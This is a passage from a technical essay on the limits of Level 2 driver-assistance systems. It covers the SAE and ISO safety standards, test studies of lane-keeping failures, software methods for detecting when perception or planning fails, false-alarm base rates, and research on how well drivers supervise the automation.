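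The distinction matters in practice because in J3016 a lapse does not call for fallback. ISO 21448 borrows the term "fallback" but also applies it when a "functional insufficiency" is detected, such as a sensor blocked by ice. The definition does not specify whether the driver or the software has to detect the ice, but under it a blocked sensor needs a response even though nothing has broken.

Most of the crashes people argue about are lapses, in which the car did what its maker built it to do. Crashes caused by a broken part are less disputed, because investigators can look for the part and few people would defend a car that gave no warning of the failure. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode*, a 2026 report from the US crash investigator, covers two Ford cars that struck stationary vehicles at highway speed. Ford said no equipment failures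 were found in its hands-free feature, according to Collision Repair Mag. NHTSA's inquiries into Tesla cars in poor visibility, and into others that hit emergency vehicles, seem to concern lapses too.

Ford's statement could be entirely accurate and still leave open whether the design was safe enough. ISO wrote a separate standard for that question.

### ISO 21448 and hazards without a malfunction

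The older standard, ISO 26262, deals with functional safety, which means avoiding unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Engineers who apply it assume that the function is safe as specified and look for ways the hardware or software might depart from the specification. ISO 21448 instead covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which ISO defines as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies. An insufficiency may lie in the specification, such as a following distance that is too short, or in performance, such as a sensor with too little range. The 2019 version covered Levels 1 and 2, and the 2022 standard extends to every level.

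A camera with a dead chip falls under ISO 26262, while a working camera that cannot pick out an object in fog falls under ISO 21448. *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs* (van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Dutch research organisation TNO, uses the fog case to explain ISO 21448, the newer standard. A programming mistake also falls under ISO 26262, even though no part has broken, because the code has departed from its specification. An investigator who finds that the software misclassified a lorry still has to ask whether the code contained a bug or worked as designed.

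ISO divides the path to a crash into steps:

1. A triggering condition arises, such as fog.
2. It activates a functional insufficiency, such as a camera that needs more contrast.
3. The car behaves hazardously, for instance by holding its speed towards a queue.
4. Harm follows if there is something to hit and nobody gains control in time.

Drivers can contribute to this sequence through misuse, which ISO divides into direct and indirect. Direct misuse helps cause the hazardous behaviour, as when a driver uses a motorway feature in town. Indirect misuse makes the behaviour harder to control, and ISO gives the example of a driver who falls asleep with a hands-free Level 2 feature on. The standard covers misuse a maker could reasonably foresee, but not deliberate abuse, such as attaching an object to the steering wheel to fool the sensor that checks for hands.

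One of ISO's worked examples is a Level 2 car with a camera that monitors the driver. A road condition exposes a weakness in the car's sensing, and the car follows the wrong path. The driver is not paying attention, and a second condition exposes a weakness in the camera, which fails to detect the inattention. Harm in this example requires the wrong path, the inattention and the camera's failure to occur together. ISO counts both weaknesses as functional insufficiencies.

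For Level 2, the most important difference between J3016 and ISO 21448 is how they treat driver inattention. J3016 only assigns the driver the job of watching. ISO 21448 requires the designer to consider the car's hazardous behaviour in combination with foreseeable inattention, so a maker has not finished the analysis if it answers every lapse with "the driver should have been watching".

The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the designers know about them. The table, which follows Becker and colleagues, lists the work each group requires.

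| | Known to the designers | Unknown to the designers |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | Change or restrict the feature to reduce the risk | Search for these scenarios by analysis, simulation, and road and track tests |
| Not hazardous | The feature already handles these scenarios | No search needed |

Hazardous scenarios can be known to the maker, such as a design gap it is aware of, or unknown, such as an object it did not foresee. If a test drive reveals that the software follows wet tram rails as if they were lane lines, an unknown hazardous scenario becomes a known one. It is no longer hazardous once the maker has changed the software and shown that the change works. The industry experts whom Becker and colleagues interviewed agreed that makers are unlikely ever to eliminate all unknown hazardous scenarios. Those that remain are part of the risk that the maker accepts at launch, and ISO added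 a clause in 2022 on watching for them once customers are driving the cars.

ISO's headings list four sorts of remedy for known hazardous scenarios: modifying the system, restricting the function, handing over authority, and addressing foreseeable misuse. Restricting the function or handing over authority would often require the system to detect its limits, since a feature can't slow down or hand over to the driver because of glare without detecting the glare. But a maker might modify the system instead, by fitting a better camera.

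How much a maker has to do also depends on how it judges the driver. In the 2019 version of SOTIF, as Becker and colleagues describe it, a hazardous event needs further work if it could cause harm and is not simply controllable. Unlike ISO 26262, SOTIF does not then give each hazard a graded safety level. A maker that assumes an alert Level 2 driver will judge more lapses controllable than one that assumes a drowsy driver, and can justify doing less about them.

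Even a simple feature can have many possible triggers. Becker and colleagues analysed only lane centring and lane changing, on a hypothetical Level 3 motorway system, and found 59 potential triggering events in the sensors, algorithms and other parts of the system, and another 22 in foreseeable misuse. Some would be familiar to any driver, such as a camera's inability to detect black ice. Others come from the way the software works. Where lane markings are missing, for example, the system may follow the vehicle ahead, even if that vehicle is swerving. The analysis was done on paper, without simulation or testing, and Becker and colleagues did not present the list as complete.

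### A stopped fire engine

Suppose a car with a Level 2 motorway feature switched on hits a fire engine stopped in its lane, and neither the car nor the driver brakes. The crash could have any of six explanations.

| Kind | Why the car did not brake | Under clause 3.17 | Main ISO standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component fault | The radar had lost power a minute earlier | System failure | 26262 |
| ODD exit that a map or clock can show | The car had left the motorway and was on a town street | Neither failure nor lapse | 21448 |
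| Degraded sensing | Low sun behind the fire engine washed out the image | Lapse | 21448 |
| Known design gap | The feature disregards stationary objects above a certain speed | Lapse | 21448 |
| Unforeseen object or event | The fire engine stood across the lane with its ladder out, which no training image or test had included | Lapse | 21448 |
| Confident misreading | The software classified the fire engine as a sign above the road | Lapse | 21448 |

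The damage would look much the same whichever explanation was true. An investigator would need the car's fault log, position and recorded images to tell the first three explanations apart, and the maker's design and training records to tell the others apart. Two explanations may also both be true, if the sun degraded the image just enough for the software to misclassify it.

Under J3016, the driver had the same duty to brake in each case, but the software's chance of recognising the problem varied greatly. A routine self-check should detect a radar without power. In the last case, the software's output did not include the fire engine in the lane.

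The classification can also change over time. The first crash into a fire engine with its ladder out may come from an unforeseen scenario, but if the maker studies that crash and does not change the software, the next crash of that kind comes from a known design gap.

### Level 2 cars on rural roads

On ordinary roads, drivers may run into such limits every few minutes. In *Assisted Driving Functions (L2) on rural roads*, Kühn, Bende and colleagues (2025) tested three electric cars, a premium, a compact and a midrange model, for German, Austrian and Swiss road-safety bodies. The 231.9 km route around Lake Constance was two-thirds rural road. The test drivers said "trigger" aloud whenever they had to intervene, the system handed back control, or the car did something they would have done differently. They then rated how critical each situation was, from 0 to 10.

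In about 24 hours of driving they recorded 262 such events, or roughly one every five minutes, and 139 of these were on rural roads. The ten commonest types on rural roads were:

| What happened | Events | Average criticality |
|---|---|---|
| Car headed into the oncoming lane in a bend | 24 | 5.4 |
| Car ran off the edge of its lane in a bend | 24 | 4.7 |
| Speed did not suit the road layout | 19 | 5.1 |
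| System slowed the car | 12 | 3.6 |
| End of a speed limit missed, set speed too low | 12 | 1.6 |
| Speed limit sign missed, set speed changed too late | 10 | 3.4 |
| Car headed into the oncoming lane on a straight | 8 | 3.6 |
| Driver overruled the feature, or it switched itself off | 6 | 2.3 |
| Vehicle ahead turned off, and the car braked inappropriately | 5 | 2.8 |
| Stationary car ahead | 3 | 3.5 |

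The headline rate needs careful interpretation because it includes missed speed limits that the drivers found merely annoying. The ratings are also subjective, and none of the ten types averaged 7 or above, the band that the researchers called critical. Still, 56 of the 139 events involved a car leaving its lane or heading out of it, which on a rural road can mean a head-on crash. Only three involved stationary vehicles, which feature heavily in the disputed crashes. A driver could therefore use a feature for hours and learn a great deal about how it handles bends but almost nothing about how it handles stopped cars.

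The other 123 events took place on motorways and in built-up areas, which together made up only a third of the distance, so rural roads were not obviously worse than the rest of the route.

Many of the rural events can be classified in more than one way. Makers developed these features mainly for motorways, and a map would have shown that the cars were not on one. But drivers could switch the features on wherever the lane markings were good enough, and no law limited them to motorways. Some lane departures occurred because the system did not recognise the markings, which is a sensing problem. Others look like a design limit, since Kühn and colleagues could reproduce them on a test track in Austria by choosing suitable speeds (49 to 78 km/h) and bend radii (50 to 243 metres).

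In one of the track tests, the driver followed another car around the circuit about 15 times at 60 km/h, and the driver-assistance feature coped with a right-hand bend each time. The car in front then sped up to 70 km/h before the bend, and the test car drifted partly into the oncoming lane. The sideways acceleration needed in a bend is the square of the speed divided by the radius, so the extra 10 km/h raised it by 36 per cent.

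Kühn and colleagues concluded that drivers should not use current Level 2 features on rural roads in general. The organisations behind the study had already argued in a position paper that a car should either support a person who does the driving or drive itself, with nothing in between. In the tests, lane centring sometimes shut down in the middle of a bend without any notice. When a notice did come, it came only at the moment the feature switched off, and it repeatedly caught the drivers unaware. The researchers therefore want an early, clear warning as the system nears a limit, such as its limit on sideways acceleration in bends.

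## How software can recognise that it has reached a limit

A car could give the early warning in bends that Kühn and colleagues asked for with a simple calculation, because a map can supply the bend's radius before the car arrives. Suppose a lane-centring feature can manage at most 3 m/s² of sideways acceleration. In a bend with a radius of 100 metres, it reaches that limit at about 62 km/h. If the car is approaching at 75 km/h, the software can warn the driver several seconds before the bend.

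Most limits are harder to calculate. The software usually has to detect a problem from its camera images or its own output, which may themselves be wrong. Engineers have six main methods, which suit different kinds of unhandled scenario.

| Method | What the software compares | Can catch | Usually misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map and geofence checks | Position, road type, speed and time with the ODD | ODD exits that a map or clock can show; a few known design gaps, such as tight bends | Glare, debris, stopped vehicles |
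| Blockage and visibility estimates | Image quality with a minimum | Degraded sensing | Clear images that the software misinterprets |
| Plausibility checks | One sensor with another | Component faults, degraded sensing, some confident misreadings | Conditions that affect every sensor |
| Uncertainty and out-of-distribution detection | A network's answers with each other, or a scene with the training data | Degraded sensing, some unforeseen objects | Confident misreadings |
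| Disagreement between two driving systems | Two steering angles or planned paths | Gaps and misreadings that only one system has | Errors that both systems make |
| Models trained on past failures or takeovers | The present scene with recorded ones | Known design gaps and other recurring trouble | Unforeseen objects and events |

### Map checks, dirty lenses and fog

A geofence is a boundary on a digital map. The software finds the car's position, looks up the road, and compares the road type, speed and time of day with the ODD. If any of them does not match, the software can keep the feature from switching on. With an up-to-date map, this check should rarely give a false alarm.

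Passing this check is only weak evidence that the system can handle the situation. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), an overview that uses aircraft landing as its test case, points out that the limits of an ODD do not always match the limits of a neural network's training data. Engineers often choose a neural network because they cannot specify everything it will encounter. A car may therefore be on an approved motorway at an approved speed and still face a scene unlike anything in its training data.

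A second neural network can find dirt on a lens by labelling every pixel of the image as clear, transparent, semi-transparent or opaque. The dirt's position matters, since mud over the lane ahead is worse than mud over the sky. Beránek, Diviš and Gruber (2025), in *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, compared nine such networks on WoodScape, a public set of 5,000 images from the car-parts supplier Valeo. The best labelled 94.0% of pixels correctly. They also found that 685 images had plainly wrong labels, and that the original test set contained frames from the same sequences as the training set, so earlier scores on it are probably too high. Even with a perfect map of the dirt, the maker would still have to decide how much dirt should trigger an alert to the driver.

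These detectors can miss almost all faults they weren't designed to detect. *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions* (Ma, Yan and Wu, 2026) describes a detector for surveillance cameras that caught 92.5% of faults in a stress test, with false alarms on 2.5% of normal sequences. On a separate public dataset, it caught 67% of the faults it was designed to detect and under 2% of the others.

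Fog is measurable because it reduces contrast predictably with distance. In the standard model, the share of contrast that remains at distance d is e^(−βd), where β is larger in thicker fog. Visibility is the distance at which 5% remains, or about 3/β. *FogDrive* (2026), a synthetic driving dataset, uses visibilities of roughly 165, 100 and 50 metres. At a visibility of 50 metres, an object 100 metres away retains only 0.25% of its contrast.

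A car with two forward cameras can estimate β from the distance and brightness of the landmarks it tracks. *Estimating Fog Parameters from a Sequence of Stereo Images* (2025) reports that one such method works poorly in open country with few landmarks and among vehicles moving at a similar speed, as on a busy motorway.

Low sun should be one of the easier limits to detect, because direct light saturates the camera sensor and software can count the saturated pixels. Tesla has a degradation detection system for this purpose, which features in NHTSA's investigation. The threshold is again hard to set, because ten seconds of glare matters far more behind a lorry than on an empty road, and a blinded camera cannot show which situation the car is in.

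### Comparing one sensor with another

Software can run a plausibility check by comparing the outputs of different sensors. If the radar detects a large object 80 metres ahead but the camera software classifies the road as clear, at least one of them is wrong, and the car can slow down or alert the driver before working out which. This check can catch some errors that a neural network makes with high confidence, because it uses evidence from outside that network.

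Software can recognise a limit by comparing its sensors only if they fail at different times. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a taxonomy of faults in cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner), lists scattering in the air as a problem for both cameras and lidar. In fog, both might therefore show an occupied road as empty. Radar is better to compare them with. *FogDrive* degrades the camera and lidar data but leaves the radar data unchanged, on the grounds that artificial radar fog would not reproduce a real failure. However, mud and insects can affect all three sensors.

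Comparing sensors can also fail to reveal a stationary lorry, because software that ignores stationary objects discards the lorry's radar echo before the comparison. A car that has only cameras can compare overlapping views, but low sun may shine into all of them.

### Uncertainty and unfamiliar scenes

A neural network produces an answer for any image, including one it cannot interpret. To estimate how far to trust the answer, engineers can train several networks separately for the same job and measure how widely their answers spread. This group of networks is an ensemble. If M networks give the answers y₁ to y_M, and ȳ is their average, the variance is:

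s² = [(y₁ − ȳ)² + … + (y_M − ȳ)²] / M

The software alerts the driver if s² exceeds a threshold chosen by the maker. For example, five networks might put the vehicle ahead at 48, 49, 50, 51 and 52 metres, a variance of 2. In low sun, the same five might give 30, 45, 50, 80 and 95 metres, a variance of 570. But if all five detect no vehicle, their outputs don't differ and the software gives no alert, even if a vehicle is there. Another method, dropout, takes less computation. It runs one network several times with random parts switched off and measures the spread in the same way.

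*Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019) examined simulated failures of openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. The system's uncertainty about lane boundaries and vehicles ahead was high in direct sunlight and heavy rain. Some failures arose at the interface between perception and planning, not from vision alone. A high uncertainty figure is useful only if the path-planning software responds to it.

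Out-of-distribution detection measures how unusual a scene is compared with the training data. Engineers record the network's internal representation of each training image and fit a probability distribution to those records. The software then calculates how improbable each new image is under that distribution and issues an alert if the image is improbable enough.

This works poorly for at least one modern driving model. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) tested it on VAD, an end-to-end model, which learns to turn camera images directly into a planned path. They counted a plan as a failure if it strayed from the human driver's path by an average of more than two metres over three seconds, or would have caused a collision that the human's path avoided. By this measure, VAD's plans failed in 31% of the 5,119 frames.

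Each detector's score is the chance that it ranks a random failure above a random success. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The two out-of-distribution detectors scored 0.50 and 0.53 on VAD. The same technique did better on a network that draws a map of nearby lanes, scoring 0.64 to 0.73. The poor result on VAD is not so surprising, since a sharp bend is a familiar scene that can still be hard to drive, while an odd-looking building beside the road doesn't affect the driving.

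### Two driving systems that disagree

Fridman, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Arguing Machines*, added a second driving system to a Tesla without any access to how the first one worked. The first was an early version of Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance feature. The second was a neural network that they had trained to steer from video. Their rule for detecting a disagreement has three steps:

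1. Limit each system's steering angle to between −10 and 10 degrees, and divide by 10 so that it lies between −1 and 1.
2. Take the difference between the two in every video frame, and add up the differences over one second, or 30 frames.
3. Alert the driver if the total exceeds a threshold, δ.

A threshold of 10 worked best. This corresponds to an average disagreement of about 3.3 degrees for a full second.

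The test data came from 420 hours of Autopilot driving with 6,500 disengagements, in which either the driver or Autopilot itself ended the automated steering. The rule classified one-second windows as near a disengagement or not with 90.4% accuracy. Windows counted as near from five seconds before a disengagement to one second after it, so some correct classifications came too late to be warnings.

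Fridman and colleagues also drew equal numbers of windows from the two groups, whereas the periods around disengagements made up only about 2.6% of the time on the road. If the errors were split equally between the groups, about one in five alerts would have been correct in ordinary driving. The result was still impressive for 2017, because the second system was a small network with one camera.

Two systems can also make the same error, which comparing their outputs will not reveal. In a separate experiment, Fridman and colleagues compared two well-known image classifiers. Disagreement exposed 58% of the first classifier's errors, and in the other 42% both gave the same wrong answer. Two networks with similar designs and the same training images probably share more errors than two systems built in different ways.

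The new Mercedes-Benz CLA, now on sale, uses a related arrangement. NVIDIA supplies it with an end-to-end driving system and a parallel "classical safety stack" that adds redundancy and guardrails. On its *Mercedes Benz* page, NVIDIA calls the system "Level 2++", another label that is not defined in J3016.

### Learning from past failures

A detector can also learn from examples to recognise situations that a driving system is likely to handle badly. Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, divided about 150,000 short driving sequences from Switzerland into three equal parts. They trained a driving model on the first part. They used the second to record where the model's choices differed from the human driver's, and to train another network to predict those differences. They used the third part for testing.

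Their definition of a failure at time t was:

|A − Â| ≥ T_a or |S − Ŝ| ≥ T_s

Here A and S are the driver's steering angle and speed, Â and Ŝ are the model's, and T_a and T_s are the thresholds. The detector predicted whether this would happen at any point in the next two seconds. With the loosest thresholds, 10 degrees and 5 km/h, giving a person the riskiest 25% of driving produced a safety gain of 154% compared with giving them the same amount at regular intervals. With the tightest thresholds, the gain was 19%. The learned detector also beat dropout uncertainty.

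A quarter of the trip is a lot of manual driving, and some of the "failures" were harmless. The model did badly at junctions partly because its input didn't include where the driver was going.

In later work, *Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues (2022) trained a detector on recordings from BMW test cars, using real disengagements as examples. On 14 hours of automated driving, it predicted failures seven seconds ahead with over 85% accuracy and a false-positive rate of 20%. Camera images revealed generally difficult places, such as crowded junctions, several seconds early, while motion data revealed sudden braking or swerving just before the failure. The Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2021) acknowledged in its announcement that such a system can predict only the kinds of situation it has seen before.

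Detectors for the current generation of driving models give shorter warnings. Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *SRP*, read the internal representations of three end-to-end models while they drove in a simulator. The detector gives a risk score ℓ to each element of a scene, such as a nearby car, a lane line or the model's own plan. It then combines N scores with this formula:

g = log[(e^ℓ₁ + … + e^ℓ_N) / N]

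The exponentials give most of the weight to the highest scores, so thirty harmless cars do not hide one dangerous car as they would in a plain average.

With a threshold that gave false alarms on 5% of frames, the detector caught 50%, 73% and 71% of the failures on the three models. A failure was a collision, a departure from the route, or running a red light or stop sign. The average warning was 0.7 to 1.2 seconds, counting missed failures as zero, which works out to about 1.4 to 1.7 seconds for the failures it caught, out of a possible two.

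Liang and colleagues chose those thresholds using the test routes themselves, which makes the results look better than they should. When they set the thresholds beforehand, a simpler check of whether the model's successive plans agreed did better than their detector on one of the three models, catching 60% of failures compared with 44%.

A detector may not need access to a model's internal workings. In tests by Advani and colleagues, one trained on VAD's internal planning data scored 0.87 at predicting large departures from the human path, while one that used only the car's motion, the navigation command and the planned path scored 0.92. They also found that some of the high scores were misleading. Heading errors were common in turns and rare on straight roads, so a detector could score well just by recognising turns. Within sharp bends, every detector was close to chance at telling a good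 plan from a bad one, and an alert in every bend would be of little use to a driver.

### Predicting the next takeover

Owners of Level 2 cars take over far more often than test cars crash, so their takeovers seem to be a large and free source of examples. The *BATON* benchmark (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 162 hours of recordings from 150 volunteers who drove their own cars. It includes video of the road and the cabin, and 1,793 takeovers.

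The best model detected 28% of takeovers within the three seconds before they happened, at a rate of one false alarm per hour. Most of that success came from signals recording the driver's pedal and steering movements. When Wang and colleagues removed those signals and ended each recording at least a second before the driver acted, the best models detected 2% at most. Longer recordings and larger models made almost no difference. They concluded that the remaining signals contain little advance information about takeovers, and suggested adding measurements of the driver's gaze or physiology.

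The driving model in openpilot already predicts its own disengagements. On the 26 routes with usable logs, its predictions scored 0.29, where chance was 0.12 and a perfect score would be 1. The researchers' own model, which could use the pedal and steering signals, scored 0.77 on the same routes.

Takeovers are also an unreliable sign that the software has failed. A driver may take over to leave the motorway or let somebody in, even though the software is working correctly. And a driver who hasn't noticed a stopped lorry doesn't take over, so the recording looks like successful driving until the crash. A predictor trained on takeovers therefore learns mainly to recognise what attentive drivers notice, though the software would be most useful in the cases they miss.

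### Why confident misreadings are the hardest case

Software can mistake a stopped lorry for an overhead sign even when the lens is clean and the image resembles thousands in the training data. An ensemble of networks trained on that data may all classify the lorry as a sign. Any method that relies on the network's own output is therefore based on the same misclassification.

In one simulated encounter in *AutoAgent0* (2026), animals crossed in front of the car and an uncertainty monitor never triggered. In another encounter, the car using that monitor hit a pedestrian in the lane. These are two selected examples, so they do not give a failure rate.

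Rules about physical distance, such as braking whenever the gap to the next vehicle is too small for the speed, offer some protection when the objects in the software's model of the road are correct. *Causal Scene Narration* (2026) notes that these rules cannot detect that the software has misread a direction or invented part of the scene. They also cannot trigger braking for a vehicle that the software has not registered.

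Some recent driving models write a sentence explaining each manoeuvre, which engineers can check. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) studied 150 explanations and planned paths from NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5. Human reviewers judged a third of the explanations unreliable, usually because they did not match the scene. One explanation cited a vehicle directly ahead "in our lane" that was actually in the next lane.

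The researchers then used a language model to judge whether the planned path matched the explanation. Among the 100 plans with reliable explanations, the best version of this check flagged seven of the nine unsafe paths and raised false alarms on 18 of the 91 safe ones. An older detector, which looks for unusual camera images, flagged three of the nine unsafe paths in one version and none in another.

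But Yu and colleagues left out the 50 plans with unreliable explanations, which included eight of the 17 unsafe paths in the collection. A car on the road has no human reviewers to exclude such plans. If the model mistakes which lane a vehicle is in and plans accordingly, the explanation and the path agree, and the plan passes the check. A radar echo, or a second system built differently, has a better chance of catching such an error.

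### How many alerts would be real

Even a detector with good scores can give the driver mostly false alarms, because unhandled scenarios are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that one minute of driving in 1,000 contains an unhandled scenario, and that a detector catches 90% of these and gives a false alarm in 1% of the other minutes. About 92% of its alerts would then be false.

In 100,000 minutes of driving, 100 minutes contain an unhandled scenario, and the detector catches 90 of them. In the other 99,900 minutes, it gives 999 false alarms. Only 90 of the 1,089 alerts, or about 8%, are real. The driver gets a false alarm about every 100 minutes and a real alert about every 18 hours.

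The same detector looks very different on a worse or better driving feature:

| Minutes with an unhandled scenario | Real alerts in 100,000 minutes | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9,000 | 900 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 900 | 990 | 48% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9 | 1,000 | 1% |

As a maker improves the feature, the alerts become less credible unless the detector improves too. In the one-in-1,000 case, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to 0.09% of minutes for half the alerts to be real.

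Published detectors fall far short of that. Liang and colleagues allowed false alarms on 5% of frames, or three seconds in every minute. These frames may come in clusters, so this is not the same as 5% of minutes. *BATON* allowed one false alarm an hour, or roughly 1.7% of minutes, and its best model missed most takeovers.

A detector's false-alarm rate can also rise outside the laboratory. *RESCUE* (2026) tested detectors on robots that handle objects, and one with a threshold set for 5% false alarms had a rate of 26.5% in use. If the illustrative detector's rate rose in the same proportion, fewer than 2% of its alerts would be real.

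The low shares in the table apply mainly to detectors that try to recognise trouble in general. A geofence alert at the end of a motorway is almost always correct, and so is an alert about a lens covered in mud.

### Three seconds at 70 mph

At 70 mph a car travels 31.3 metres every second, so it covers about 94 metres during a three-second warning. Braking hard on a dry road, at an illustrative 7 m/s², it needs about 70 metres to stop. That leaves 24 metres, or roughly three-quarters of a second, for the driver to understand the alert and press the brake.

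At that speed, a car would travel 44 to 54 metres during the 1.4 to 1.7 seconds of warning in the simulator tests. A driver with a foot already over the brake could slow down in that distance but not stop. In the seven seconds that Kuhn and colleagues reported, the car would travel 219 metres, which is ample, but their detector had a false-positive rate of 20%. A lower threshold generally gives earlier alerts but more false ones.

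In fog with 50 metres of visibility, a car at 70 mph reaches an object 1.6 seconds after the object comes into view. However well the software recognises lorries, it cannot give a three-second warning in these conditions, so it has to respond to the fog itself, before any object appears.

The software also uses up some of the time. The system that Fridman and colleagues installed in a Tesla took up to 200 milliseconds to get from the camera image to the screen, during which a car at 70 mph travels another six metres. *UniSTPA* (2025), a hazard analysis of an end-to-end assistance system, lists delays between the monitoring software and the driver's display among the possible causes of an accident.

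### What the car can do about it

A car that detects a limit can warn the driver, slow down, refuse to engage the feature, or hand over control. *UniSTPA* arranges similar responses in four tiers: a takeover request, reduced performance, "functional escalation", and switching the system off.

Refusing to switch on is the safest response to get wrong, because a mistaken refusal only annoys the driver. If the feature will not switch on because the lens is dirty or the road is outside the ODD, the driver keeps driving and does not have to react within three seconds. But a refusal works only for limits that already exist when the driver presses the button.

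A warning leaves the feature running and brings the driver's attention back to the road. How useful it is depends on whether drivers still trust the alerts after several false ones, which would have to be tested in experiments with drivers.

Slowing down gives the driver more time to react without requiring them to do anything. In fog with 50 metres of visibility, a driver who reacts in one second and brakes at 7 m/s² can stop within that distance from about 45 mph. Slowing gently in response to a false alarm also does little harm, whereas braking hard may cause a rear-end collision. A maker could therefore set a low threshold for easing off the accelerator and a much higher one for emergency braking. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) describes research on this sort of gradual reduction, in which software that monitors the ODD limits what the car does before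 its performance becomes unsafe.

Handing over control is the riskiest response if the feature simply switches off. The lane-centring features that quit in the middle of a bend on the Lake Constance route did so when the driver most needed their help. A better design keeps steering as well as it can during the alert, and stops the car if the driver does not respond. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) goes further for automated vehicles by combining a monitor for incorrect behaviour with one for unfamiliar scenes. Either monitor can trigger a move to a safe state or a transfer of control to a human operator.

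Whichever response the maker chooses has to override the ordinary driving software. In the encounter with the animals in *AutoAgent0*, a distance rule detected the conflict and requested braking, but the car's planner gave a higher score to its own plan to carry on. The car then braked too late to avoid the collisions.

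## How well drivers supervise, with and without warnings

In production cars, the lane-keeping display can show "detected" while the software has low confidence in its perception. *Silence Is Not Assurance* (2026), an analysis of road data from several systems, reports that this happened for 216 seconds per hour of driving. The driver was in control for 78% of that time, often because the car was going through a turn. For the other 48 seconds per hour, the car was keeping the lane itself and gave no warning. Its position in the lane then varied much more over the next three seconds than it did when display and confidence agreed. Most of these moments presumably pass without harm, but a Level 2 driver is responsible for noticing when one is dangerous and intervening.

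Researchers who study drivers call unannounced limits silent failures, although J3016 would class most of them as lapses. *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical case, in which the software issues no alert because its picture of the road does not match the real hazard. Experimenters can stage this in a simulator, on a test track or, with more precautions, on a public road, and the results depend a good deal on the setting.

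### Attention over a long drive

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist, explained the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay about people who run industrial plants and fly aircraft. Designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the rest to a human operator, who must watch a machine that hardly ever goes wrong. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. The operator also gets out of practice at the task they must perform in an emergency. An alarm can help, but someone still has to notice if the alarm fails.

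If the same holds for cars, drivers will pay less attention as the automation improves, and will be less able to take over when it makes a mistake. The UK Department for Transport's *Understanding Human Factors in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), a review of 59 studies, reports that drivers using Level 2 are generally less attentive than drivers in manual control. In one of the simulator experiments, Greenlee and colleagues measured how well people spotted hazards over a 40-minute drive. Towards the end, people supervising Level 2 were less able to tell a dangerously stopped vehicle from a safely stopped one. They also reported more non-existent hazards as the drive went on, while people driving manually reported fewer.

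Road studies are less consistent. Shutko and colleagues found that the Tesla owners they observed kept their eyes on the road 89% of the time with Autopilot on. Ahlström and colleagues found that Level 2 made drivers on a Swedish motorway sleepier at night but had little or no effect by day. In several other on-road experiments, drivers were as engaged with Level 2 as without it.

Experience seems to explain part of this disagreement. The experiments that found no loss of engagement used people who were new to the feature, and novelty keeps people interested. Dunn and colleagues followed drivers for up to 20 months and found that experienced Level 2 users were nearly twice as likely to do something else, such as use a phone, with the system on as when driving manually. Newcomers did this less, so short drives with first-time users probably understate complacency. Danger also matters. Inattention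 in a simulator can't injure anyone, so simulator studies may overstate complacency.

*Vehicle automation can leave drivers "out of the loop" and at risk*, a 2025 announcement from Macquarie University, describes a simulator study in which people using automation overestimated their awareness and readiness to respond. They also recognised hazards more slowly than people who were driving.

### What drivers know about the limits

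A driver whose attention wanders could still look up where the system tends to fail, if they knew where that was. In a simulator experiment (DeGuzman, 2019, *Driver Gaze Behaviour*), 16 drivers first learned to identify predictable failures. They changed how they monitored the road before a predictable failure, and they put their hands on the wheel and took over sooner than at an unpredictable one. This supports the carmakers' requirement, in the project Tellis described, that Level 2 sensing be predictable.

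Few owners have had such training. The Department for Transport found widespread ignorance of what the systems cannot do. In a survey by Zhang and colleagues, only 9% of more than 700 respondents knew that Autopilot could not accurately detect pedestrians at night. About 20% wrongly thought they could take their hands off the wheel while it was on. When Novakazi and colleagues let people try Level 2 and Level 4 modes on the road, 10% understood both modes and who was responsible in each.

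Owning a car with such a system does not seem to improve drivers' understanding of it. Two surveys found that owners knew no more than people who had never used one. Drivers who rated their own understanding highly did badly on tests of the system's limitations. Using the system corrects some misunderstandings over time, but it can also create new ones. In a simulator study, Itoh found that drivers who had seen adaptive cruise control brake for vehicles coming to a stop then expected it to brake for vehicles that were already stationary.

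Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021), in *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*, tested for NHTSA whether an accurate description would make people supervise better. They gave 96 drivers an Infiniti with adaptive cruise control and either a more or a less capable version of automated steering. Half the drivers learned from a presentation that they might have to intervene "in rare circumstances", which suited the more capable version. The others learned that they would probably have to intervene. Because the presentation matched the car for only some drivers, the researchers could separate the effect of what drivers expected from the effect of what the car did.

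On a 36-mile public route, drivers with high expectations had about three times the odds of keeping their hands off the wheel most of the time, whichever version of the steering they had. The estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.0 to 9.3. On a test track afterwards, neither the presentation nor the steering version significantly affected how quickly drivers dealt with an emergency.

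Better instruction may therefore change what drivers do with their hands without making them react faster in a crisis. DeGuzman and Donmez, whose work the Department for Transport also covers, think it is impractical for drivers to memorise every limitation and would rather teach them that the system can make mistakes anywhere. That seems sensible, but it requires the constant vigilance that Bainbridge thought people could not sustain.

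### Watching an obstacle and hitting it

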